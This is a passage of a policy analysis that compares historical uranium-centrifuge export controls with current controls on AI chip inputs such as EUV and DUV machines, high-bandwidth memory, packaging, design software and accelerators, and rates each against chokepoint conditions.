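The sixth condition for a chokepoint is that the buyer cannot make the input at home within the time that matters. Few inputs meet this condition forever, but a control can still be worthwhile if home production takes long enough. Location features could take up to eight years to become common in AI chips, and China could expand its own chip production in that time.

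### Estimates from the 1960s

In 1960, Union Carbide studied secret centrifuge plants for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and divided countries into three classes by how industrialised they were. It revised its estimates in 1964, after building its own centrifuges. The table uses the summaries published by the National Security Archive. Its figures are the approximate number of years from starting work to having a plant that could produce uranium for a weapon.

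| Class | Examples in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Y, limited industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Z, little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with help from a class X country | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Foreign help mattered most to the countries with the least industry. In the 1964 estimates, some knowledge of American work saved a class X country three years and a class Y country two. Class Y countries also had to import some equipment, and class Z countries, the least industrialised, could not succeed without foreign advisers and equipment. If the estimates were right, an export control might have stopped Egypt but would have done little to delay Sweden.

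The 1964 study put Pakistan in class Z. Pakistan did later enrich uranium for weapons, but it used stolen designs and equipment bought abroad, so its success fits the estimate fairly well. The estimate also applied only to Pakistan as it was in 1964. A country can move up a class as its industry develops, and export controls do not prevent that.

Union Carbide's experience suggests that a good team could work quickly. According to Kemp, whom the National Security Archive quotes, no more than 15 people learned within 15 months to make every component and run a group of linked centrifuges. But they started with Zippe's results and the AEC's money, and they did not have to hide. A secret foreign programme would have started with less and then had to build a whole plant.

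Officials could also badly misjudge another country's progress. In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification wrote that China would not have gaseous diffusion, an older way of enriching uranium, "for many years to come". China had already started building a diffusion plant, which it completed in 1963.

### Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes

By 2014 there were enough real programmes to compare with such forecasts. For the article arguing that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge, Kemp examined the history of 21 programmes and what the centrifuge itself requires, according to his *3 Questions* interview with MIT News. The study also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

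Kemp concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge changed little while ordinary engineering improved. State-of-the-art tools from the 1950s became commonplace, so a country could catch up without a breakthrough in centrifuge design.

Accounts of the study give different totals. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries and MIT News to 21 programmes, which would agree if one country had two programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of the twenty as having had no outside help. A country could run a small programme and still get some help, so both figures may be right. On either count, about two-thirds of the countries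 managed without something that export controls are based on them needing.

Kemp also concluded that existing policies would not have stopped these programmes, but this does not rule out that controls can delay them. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reads the article as showing that controls make the work harder, because a country has to develop the technology at home and spend time fixing problems. According to Nextgov, Kemp still considered controls useful against more powerful centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Someone who mainly wants to delay a programme by a few years can therefore accept Kemp's history and still support the controls.

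Kemp wanted governments to rely less on export controls and put more effort into the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and prestige. That advice makes sense whether the delay is short or long, since even with a long delay a government has to do something with the time.

### Countries that had help and still struggled

Libya failed to build a working enrichment programme, although Khan's network sold it centrifuge technology. Kemp argues that a government has to know how to run a research programme, and names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own politics, bureaucracy and culture. Export controls can worsen such weaknesses. A refused order might delay a competent organisation by a few months while it finds another supplier or makes the part itself, but a badly run one might never recover.

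Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's help slowed the programmes it was meant to speed up. Khan had stolen plans for a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly inaccurate, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this design. Kemp estimated that the resulting machine took Pakistan six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for programmes that developed simple machines themselves.

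The comparison probably exaggerates the harm that outside help did. Pakistan was trying to build a more complicated machine than the other countries were, and had less industry than many of them. Montgomery notes that the countries that seek help are often those least able to use it. Pakistan might have needed much longer than two years whatever it built. Still, six years is a long time for an approach that was supposed to save time.

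Buying abroad also made the programmes easier to find. Khan's customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that recognised them in one country knew what to look for elsewhere. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to a ship called the BBC China and had it intercepted. Knowledge of the machines later helped the makers of the Stuxnet computer virus sabotage Iran's enrichment plant. Iran had recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed, but according to Montgomery it could not test one with a new design until 2009.

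Export controls, intelligence work, sabotage and bad management together caused these setbacks, and it is hard to say how many years of delay each factor added. Libya's motivation may have mattered too, since Montgomery suggests the government may have wanted a bargaining chip as much as a bomb. Iraq's record is even harder to interpret. Export controls did not stop it from buying maraging steel in 1988, and the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme before anyone could see how long it would have taken.

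North Korea did much better with Khan's technology. It chose the more advanced of his two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Before that it had ordered aluminium tubes abroad, and Montgomery thinks other governments could have treated the orders as a warning and constrained the programme. Even a determined government with good engineers may have to import something at the start, but suppliers may have only a short time in which refusing to sell can hurt its programme.

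The small number of nuclear-armed countries is weak evidence that export controls delay determined buyers, because many countries that held back were not determined to build weapons. Montgomery lists countries that mostly lacked a clear motive to continue. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany only explored the idea, and Brazil and Argentina went a little further. Kemp likewise thinks most countries able to build weapons preferred good relations with the United States and its allies.

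### What Iran still had to import

Iran has spent decades trying to replace imports under a near-total American embargo. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* describes what Iran's armed forces would need to buy after American and Israeli strikes in 2026. The analysis leaves out the nuclear programme because so much of it is underground that the damage is hard to assess, but it includes machine tools, which any large engineering programme needs.

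A few Iranian companies make computer-controlled lathes and mills, which they advertise as containing controllers made by Fanuc of Japan and Siemens of Germany. A controller is the computer that turns instructions into precise movements of the cutting tool. Fanuc controllers are in an estimated 50 to 60 per cent of such machines worldwide, and Siemens controllers are in another 20 to 25 per cent. Chinese toolmakers, including one that sells to Iran, also use these controllers.

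Home production therefore moved Iran's dependence from the machine to the part that controls it. Two companies in allied countries supply at least 70 per cent of the market for these controllers, which should make the controller a good chokepoint, but CSIS found that European and Japanese rules generally stop applying after the first export. A Chinese toolmaker can buy a controller from Siemens, put it in a machine and send the machine to Tehran. CSIS recommends a clause that the European Union already requires in some contracts, which bars exporters' customers from re-exporting goods to Russia.

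Chinese machine tools are less accurate than European, Japanese and Taiwanese ones, but they are adequate for most of Iran's purposes and have already replaced most of its German imports. The controls seem to have changed where Iran buys its tools more than what it can make. Buyers often escape controls by switching suppliers like this, without meeting Kemp's standard of doing the work themselves.

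### How far behind China is

China makes its own AI accelerators, but not nearly enough of them. In *What Huawei's Horinger Data Center Reveals About China's Compute Gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

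The gap between two sites may differ from the gap between the two countries. Rhodium Group compares national totals and expects the American total to be about six or seven times the Chinese total in 2027 if policy stays fairly loose. Its Chinese total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a comparison of sites leaves out.

Chinese chips have also started to do serious commercial work. TechNode's *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that its V4.1 Flash model already serves substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. That traffic consists of users' questions answered by a finished model. The statement does not cover training a leading model, which is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

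Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones, given the difference in hardware. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with public weights, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-Weight AI Models Are 6-7 Months Behind on Cyber* (October 2026) gives that estimate for open-weight models in cybersecurity.

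The three-month gap does not show that the chip controls have gained only three months. It is measured against models that the public can use, so it leaves out anything American companies have built but not released. Chinese developers also still use a great deal of American computing power, whether rented, smuggled or bought legally, and they can train on answers from American models. Moonshot reportedly expected much longer gaps between its major releases if it lost its computing power abroad, so its present position is weak evidence of how well it would do with Chinese chips alone.

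### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Critics of the controls often argue that they pushed China into making its own chips sooner. In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* added figures to this argument, citing a *South China Morning Post* report on Morgan Stanley data. The data covered 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. The share of newly listed companies working on technologies where China depended on foreign suppliers rose from fewer than one in ten in 2022 to about one in five in 2026. The 2026 group had 21 companies, 19 of them closely connected with semiconductors. The share contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

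The trend is what one would expect if the controls had created a market for Chinese suppliers. A Chinese factory has much more reason to try an untested domestic machine once the best foreign one needs a licence that may never be granted. Euronews (2025) also reports that Beijing responded to the controls with subsidies and emergency financing, which helped companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance replace Nvidia's chips where they could.

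But a stock market listing measures whether investors will pay for a company's shares, and is much weaker evidence that its machines work. The figures also cannot show what would have happened without the controls. Euronews itself describes the drive for self-reliance as long-standing, and it was official policy years before the 2022 controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that China's capacity to make older kinds of chip grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and much of that period came before October 2022.

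TechRadar suggests that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended now. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's recent sales of licensed chips there, or Moonshot's fears about losing its overseas computing power.

Market shares can also be misleading here. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would supply 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Suppose a country buys 100 chips, 30 of them domestic. If a control cuts imports from 70 to 30 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share rises from 30 to 50 per cent even though the country gets 40 fewer chips. Judging the controls therefore requires the total number of chips as well as the domestic share.

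A control can speed up a domestic industry and still delay the buyer. Suppose China would take 15 years to make accelerators as good as Nvidia's under free trade, but only ten under export controls. For most of those ten years, Chinese developers would have fewer or worse chips than they could have imported under free trade. After that, withholding American chips would no longer delay them. Whether the controls benefit the United States depends on how much the first ten years matter compared with the next five.

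Montgomery asks much the same question about nuclear technology. Restricting a good may signal to the buyer that it is strategically valuable and worth making at home. Selling it may discourage home production and give the seller chances to monitor the buyer or sabotage the goods. Huang made the argument about home production for Nvidia's chips, but not the one about monitoring and sabotage.

### The same chips become more capable

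The barrier Kemp describes disappeared because the basic centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. But the best AI systems keep improving, so a Chinese developer's lag can last as long as the leader keeps its advantage.

Any particular AI ability, however, gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, or 750 times less. At the average rate, it would have become only about 47 times cheaper in 18 months.

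Part of the fall comes from better chips and lower prices, which do nothing for a company that is stuck with its old hardware. The rest comes from better models and software, and these make the old hardware more useful. Suppose, to use an invented split, that new hardware and price cuts account for a factor of 2 and better methods for a factor of 6.5, which together make 13. A company with 1,000 chips that can answer a million questions a day at some level of ability could then answer

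1 million × 6.5 = 6.5 million

questions a day after one year, and about 42 million after two. If a million a day was enough, it could do the job with about 154 chips after one year and 24 after two. An export control would have kept every new chip out of the country, and the company would still have gained a great deal.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how long a lead in computing power delays a rival. Suppose that the leader needs all its computing power to reach a new ability, and that the rival has 1/*r* as much. The rival has to wait until the computing needed has fallen by a factor of *r*. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

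*t* = log *r* ÷ log *g*

The next table applies this to the leads that Rhodium Group projects for different policies and years, using two values of *g*. The first, 13, wrongly attributes the whole fall in cost to better methods. The second, 3, is an invented figure for slower progress. Epoch AI's estimate is for the cost of running models, and the cost of training one to a given level may fall at a different rate.

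| American lead in computing power | Wait if the computing needed falls 3-fold a year | Wait if it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 8 months |
| 12 times | 27 months | 12 months |
| 17 times | 31 months | 13 months |

Increasing a lead in computing power from 5 to 17 times the rival's adds only about 13 months to the rival's wait in the slower case and 6 in the faster one. The wait is even shorter if the rival adds chips in the meantime.

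The calculation assumes that both sides know the same methods and use all their computing power for the same thing, and neither is quite true. Raschka's three-month gap is shorter than every figure in the table. One likely reason is distillation, which lets a developer skip some of the work that would otherwise need computing power. Another is that American companies also use their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so their best model does not get all of it.

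### How long is long enough

A year's delay may be nearly worthless or extremely valuable, depending on what happens during it. According to Rhodium Group, much of the argument in Washington is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the first country whose AI can build its own successors gains a decisive lead, a delay of a few months at the right moment could determine which country that is. But if the effects come gradually, the delayed country goes through the same stages a little later, and the controls will have given it more reason to build its own chip industry.

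Some supporters of controls, including Anthropic, think self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American developers should limit their own speed, according to Rhodium Group. They believe the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too, and that American companies could use a year's lead to make their models safer. Centrifuge controls never had this purpose, since the countries that enforced them were not trying to slow their own enrichment.

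In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can slow China down but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner recommends combining narrower restrictions with steady investment in American research and industry.

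## Which AI hardware inputs meet the conditions

Wessner recommends narrower restrictions, which would force governments to choose which inputs to control. The main candidates are EUV machines, DUV machines with their parts and servicing, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging, chip design software and finished accelerators.

Senator Ricketts is leading the MATCH Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill. The Act has its own test for "chokepoint" equipment, which his office describes as tools that adversaries cannot produce themselves (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). This test covers only the sixth condition. A tool that China cannot make but can buy in five countries would pass, although withholding it would be very hard.

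### EUV machines

EUV machines let a factory fit more transistors into the same area of a chip, and export controls have kept them out of China altogether. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best mass-production process at the Chinese foundry SMIC reaches 113 million.

China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that a prototype existed. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. By mid-2026 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. One Chinese research group had reached about 100 watts of EUV light,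 against roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. Each wafer takes longer to print with a dimmer source, so even a working machine might make few chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made advanced lithography to arrive only after 2030. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, so the dates are uncertain.

EUV machines come closest to meeting all six conditions. Only one company makes them, and nobody could mistake one for ordinary factory equipment. A factory needs only a few, which would normally weaken a control, but they are almost impossible to obtain unnoticed. The condition they meet least well is having no substitute, because SMIC can make worse but still useful chips with DUV machines.

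The closest centrifuge counterpart is the balancing machine, but companies in several countries make those, so no single government could withhold them.

### DUV machines, parts and servicing

DUV machines matter more for the chips China can make today. The best are immersion machines, which print finer patterns through a thin layer of liquid over the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that every advanced chip China makes comes from ASML machines already installed there, so China has no good substitute for them.

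The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict the most advanced immersion machines. But Grunewald and Akula (2026) write in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that companies from both countries can still sell older ones to China, because the American rules of December 2024 exempt them. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts, allied companies also provide servicing that American companies are not allowed to provide.

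The MATCH Act is meant to end this difference. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a ban on selling chokepoint equipment to anyone in China and restrictions on five named chipmakers. Legislators have since dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have Washington ask allies to require licences for servicing at key Chinese factories and to refuse most exports to those factories.

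Immersion machines are easy to recognise, but they can print chips for cars as well as for AI, and a factory may change what it makes after the sale. This is a problem for the third condition. A ban on all Chinese buyers avoids it because officials don't have to judge each factory, but the ban also blocks many harmless sales.

Chinese companies have started making immersion machines in small numbers. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, planned to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a target of 12 by the end of 2026 from the *Financial Times*, which attributes the work to a related company, Yuliangsheng. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so even 12 would equal only 9 per cent of that. The Chinese design resembles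 an ASML model from 2008, and chipmakers are still testing it on simpler chips. Its makers have not published its speed or accuracy.

The Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for light sources. Huawei is investing in Chinese suppliers of lenses and light sources. Iran's machine tools similarly have Japanese and German controllers. Controls on parts could therefore slow domestic production, though parts are much easier to hide than whole machines.

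CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck, and 2025 figures from Tom's Hardware support this. Chinese suppliers had over 40 per cent of their home market for etching and deposition tools and 25 per cent for measuring tools, but only 18 per cent for lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. Lithography is therefore a better target for export controls than etching, where Chinese factories are already replacing foreign tools.

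DUV machines fall furthest short on the condition that suppliers act together. ASML has almost the whole immersion market, but the Dutch and American governments disagree about what it should sell. Chinese production could also make the MATCH Act's test hard to apply. If China built five working machines, a lawyer could argue that it can now produce them, although five would not supply one large chipmaker. Grunewald and Akula suggest a better standard, based on what China can realistically make in large quantities.

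The DUV machine's closest counterpart is again the balancing machine. DUV servicing has no close counterpart, because a centrifuge workshop could use one balancing machine for years while depending less on its maker than a chip factory does on the maker of its DUV machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula. It is the closest match for maraging steel, since a manufacturer must keep buying it to make more chips. Making a million accelerators with eight stacks each takes eight million stacks, which is hard to buy unnoticed. HBM is also easy to recognise, since most of the demand comes from makers of AI chips.

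The December 2024 rules restrict sales to China of HBM and many tools for making it. They do not cover machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that future generations of HBM will probably need. The Bureau of Industry and Security also left CXMT, China's leading memory maker, off the Entity List. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 per cent of its revenue in China.

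Chinese companies had time to stockpile HBM before the rules took effect. They bought about 6 million stacks from Samsung while the rules were being prepared, and another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the start date. Grunewald and Akula calculate that this was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's accelerators. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that little of the memory for Huawei's chips this year is Chinese-made HBM.

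| Memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The first row lists a partial substitute. Huawei's chip with the slower memory moves data half as fast as its predecessor. Huawei intends the chip for reading users' questions, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than writing the answers.

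Reports conflict on how much HBM China can produce. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies could make enough HBM that year for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, but stressed how uncertain this was. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. In August Notebookcheck reported that CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E, a newer generation, with hardly any usable output. These reports suggest that CXMT is developing new generations of HBM faster than it can mass-produce them.

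Home production is the weakest condition for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips also do more calculation for each gigabyte of memory, 2.7 times as much in 2026 and 9 times in 2028. Multiplying the two gives the gap in computing power:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

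2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia this year. By 2028 it accounts for only about half, and better memory supply alone would no longer bring Huawei close. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

HBM production is otherwise concentrated. Three companies make 97 per cent of the world's supply, and the two South Korean ones have followed American rules.

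### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging places processors and memory side by side on a piece of silicon with thousands of fine connections. It gives Huawei a way to make up for weaker lithography, as TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) notes. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the current Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit in only 20 per cent more transistors, so the remaining factor of

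4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

must come mostly from larger processors or more of them in each package.

Packages with more parts fail more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each part has a 98 per cent chance of being attached successfully, and that one failure ruins the package. A package with ten parts would then work 82 per cent of the time, and one with 20 parts 67 per cent. Each failure also wastes good processors and scarce memory. Huawei's plans therefore depend heavily on its packaging partners.

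The legal position on advanced packaging is less clear. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory Is Key to China’s AI Ambition* says sanctions do not directly target it. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, as severely constrained. Both can be right, since a Chinese company may be unable to use TSMC's service while a Chinese plant can still buy most packaging machines. Grunewald and Akula want the United States to add Chinese packaging companies to the Entity List and to restrict several more tools over which they think it has leverage, including those for hybrid bonding.

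Packaging probably meets few of the conditions. Plants need physical machines, but these last for years and can work on many kinds of chip, so an order reveals little. A chip that uses slower memory may also manage with simpler packaging. Packaging seems to fall furthest short on the home production condition. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are developing machines for assembling HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. All of this is tentative, because there is little public evidence of how well Chinese plants perform. Packaging is a service that a specialist factory performs, and it has no close counterpart among centrifuge materials and machines.

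### Chip design software

Engineers use design software to lay out a chip's transistors and check for mistakes before the foundry makes it. Three companies with American operations lead the market, which makes supply easy to coordinate. The controls of December 2024 cover some chip-related software, but the US government has already lifted the broader restrictions it imposed in 2025.

Chip design software meets the first condition least well. A buyer can get a program as a file, without a shipment of goods, and use one copy for many designs. Engineers also use the same programs for phone chips and AI accelerators. Suppliers can still withhold updates and technical support, which matter most when a foundry changes its manufacturing process. An older copy may be enough to design a chip for an older process.

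China has its own suppliers of chip design software, such as Empyrean. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 Empyrean's head and several other industry leaders called China's chip tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". The state is redirecting a $47.5 billion investment fund towards lithography and design software. Huawei designs its own accelerators, but that does not show how far its engineers have replaced American design software. There is too little evidence to say how good a substitute Chinese software is or how soon it could catch up.

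No centrifuge material or machine is comparable. The nearest parallel is the knowledge the Atomic Energy Commission tried to classify in 1960, which was also easy to copy once someone had it.

### Finished accelerators

Finished accelerators correspond to finished centrifuges. Current rules allow case-by-case exports to China of chips up to about the level of the H200, and the AI Overwatch Act would rule out exports of the next generation for now. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department more power over Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

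Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Most of Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The true gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's accelerators but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

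Accelerators are easy to identify and a leading developer needs a great many, which makes them easier to control, though large-scale smuggling has reduced this advantage. The US government can block sales without asking an ally, but it has changed its policy on doing so several times.

AI chips meet the substitution condition least well. Weaker Chinese-made chips, rented chips and distillation do not fully replace a large supply of Nvidia chips inside China, but together they have kept Chinese models fairly close to the best American ones.

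### Equipment first or chips first

The case for controlling equipment first is that refusing a few exports can prevent the production of a very large number of chips. Few companies make lithography machines, Chinese companies will take years to match them, and installed machines need spare parts and engineers.

Equipment controls can also accompany chip sales. Grunewald and Akula argue that if Washington sells H200s to draw customers away from Huawei, it also needs strong HBM controls to limit how many competing chips Huawei can make in the meantime.

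The main problem is time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 100 lithography machines and would normally add ten a year. If suppliers stop selling new ones, it has 100 machines after three years instead of 130, a reduction of 23 per cent. If they also stop servicing the old ones and a tenth fail each year, it has

100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73

machines, which is 44 per cent below what it would have had. A servicing ban therefore works faster than a sales ban, provided that Chinese engineers cannot do the repairs. Chinese factories have been preparing for that possibility, according to Tom's Hardware.

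Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis which found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Chinese companies bought 7 million memory stacks in one month, and the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, about five times as long, to adopt matching rules. Lithography machines take longer than memory stacks to build and deliver, but 150 days would still help a buyer with orders already in progress.

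A control on accelerators takes effect with the next shipment, and the quantities are large enough to matter. The licensing rule of January 2026 might permit a million H200s, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, and these would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire production this year. If Washington approved every chip the rule allows and Nvidia shipped them, China would gain more computing power this year than it would lose if an equipment control stopped Huawei's production completely.

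Equipment controls also impose much of their cost on allies. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American law. American toolmakers lose sales too. Applied Materials expects to lose at least $600 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year. But the main loser from a ban on accelerators is Nvidia, an American company, and the American government would decide whether to impose the ban.

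For the next year or two, the case for controlling chips is stronger than the case for controlling equipment, because new equipment controls would have almost no effect on how much computing power Chinese developers have by then. Equipment controls matter more for the 2030s. Controlling HBM is useful in both periods, because manufacturers use it up and a shortage also limits China's domestic chip production. The effect is probably strongest now, after the stockpile has run out and before CXMT's output grows.

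### Keeping the supply chain easy to inspect

Governments might also want a concentrated supply chain for a reason unrelated to staying ahead of China. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may one day decide to limit the most powerful AI and should keep the ability to do so. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let one another check compliance.

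Such checks require inspectors to know where new chips go. A few factories now make nearly all high-end AI chips, so inspectors could track most of these chips from the start. Barnett calls this concentration "a governance asset" and thinks preserving it would be much easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. Barnett argues that governments should at least keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.

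Belfield would use the same concentration to give governments that want advanced chips a reason to accept rules on AI. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import these chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI.

One objection to controls is that they give other countries a reason to build a second supply chain. Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases by Chinese chip factories rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in three years. Since the end of 2025, China has also required chipmakers to get at least half the equipment for new factory capacity from domestic suppliers. The rule guarantees Chinese toolmakers some customers even if their machines are worse. The controls explain only part of the change, but they have made dependence on foreign suppliers look much riskier.

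A second supply chain would weaken Belfield's proposal more than Barnett's, because a country that can make enough good chips no longer needs to accept inspections in order to import them. But inspectors could still monitor a Chinese supply chain if it consisted of a few large factories and Beijing had joined the agreement. Chinese industry leaders are calling for consolidation. The serious difficulty would arise if China had its own factories and refused inspections, and years of export controls might make it more likely to refuse.

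Selling equipment freely would not keep the supply chain concentrated either, because it would help China build factories sooner. A government that cared mainly about inspection would do better to withhold the equipment and offer computing power in a form it could monitor. Barnett prefers offering remote access over selling chips to many small buyers, because remote access keeps the chips in large data centres that are easy to find. The American rule of November 2026 restricts remote access for Chinese companies, so the aims of staying ahead and making later inspection easy can lead to opposite policies.

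The concentration of chip production would also become less useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a few ordinary graphics cards became enough to train a dangerous model, watching chip factories would no longer help much.

### The inputs compared

"Strong" means that an input meets the condition well, and "thin" marks a rating based on little public evidence. The rating for purchases reflects how hard it is to buy enough without anyone noticing, whether because of the quantity or the size of each item.

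| Input | Physical input needed | No good substitute | Distinct from ordinary trade | Few suppliers, acting together | Purchases hard to hide | No adequate home production soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong (thin) |
| DUV machines, parts and servicing | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial (thin) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak (thin) |
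| Advanced packaging | Strong | Partial (thin) | Weak (thin) | Partial (thin) | Weak (thin) | Weak (thin) |
| Chip design software | Weak | Unclear (thin) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Unclear (thin) |
| Finished accelerators | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
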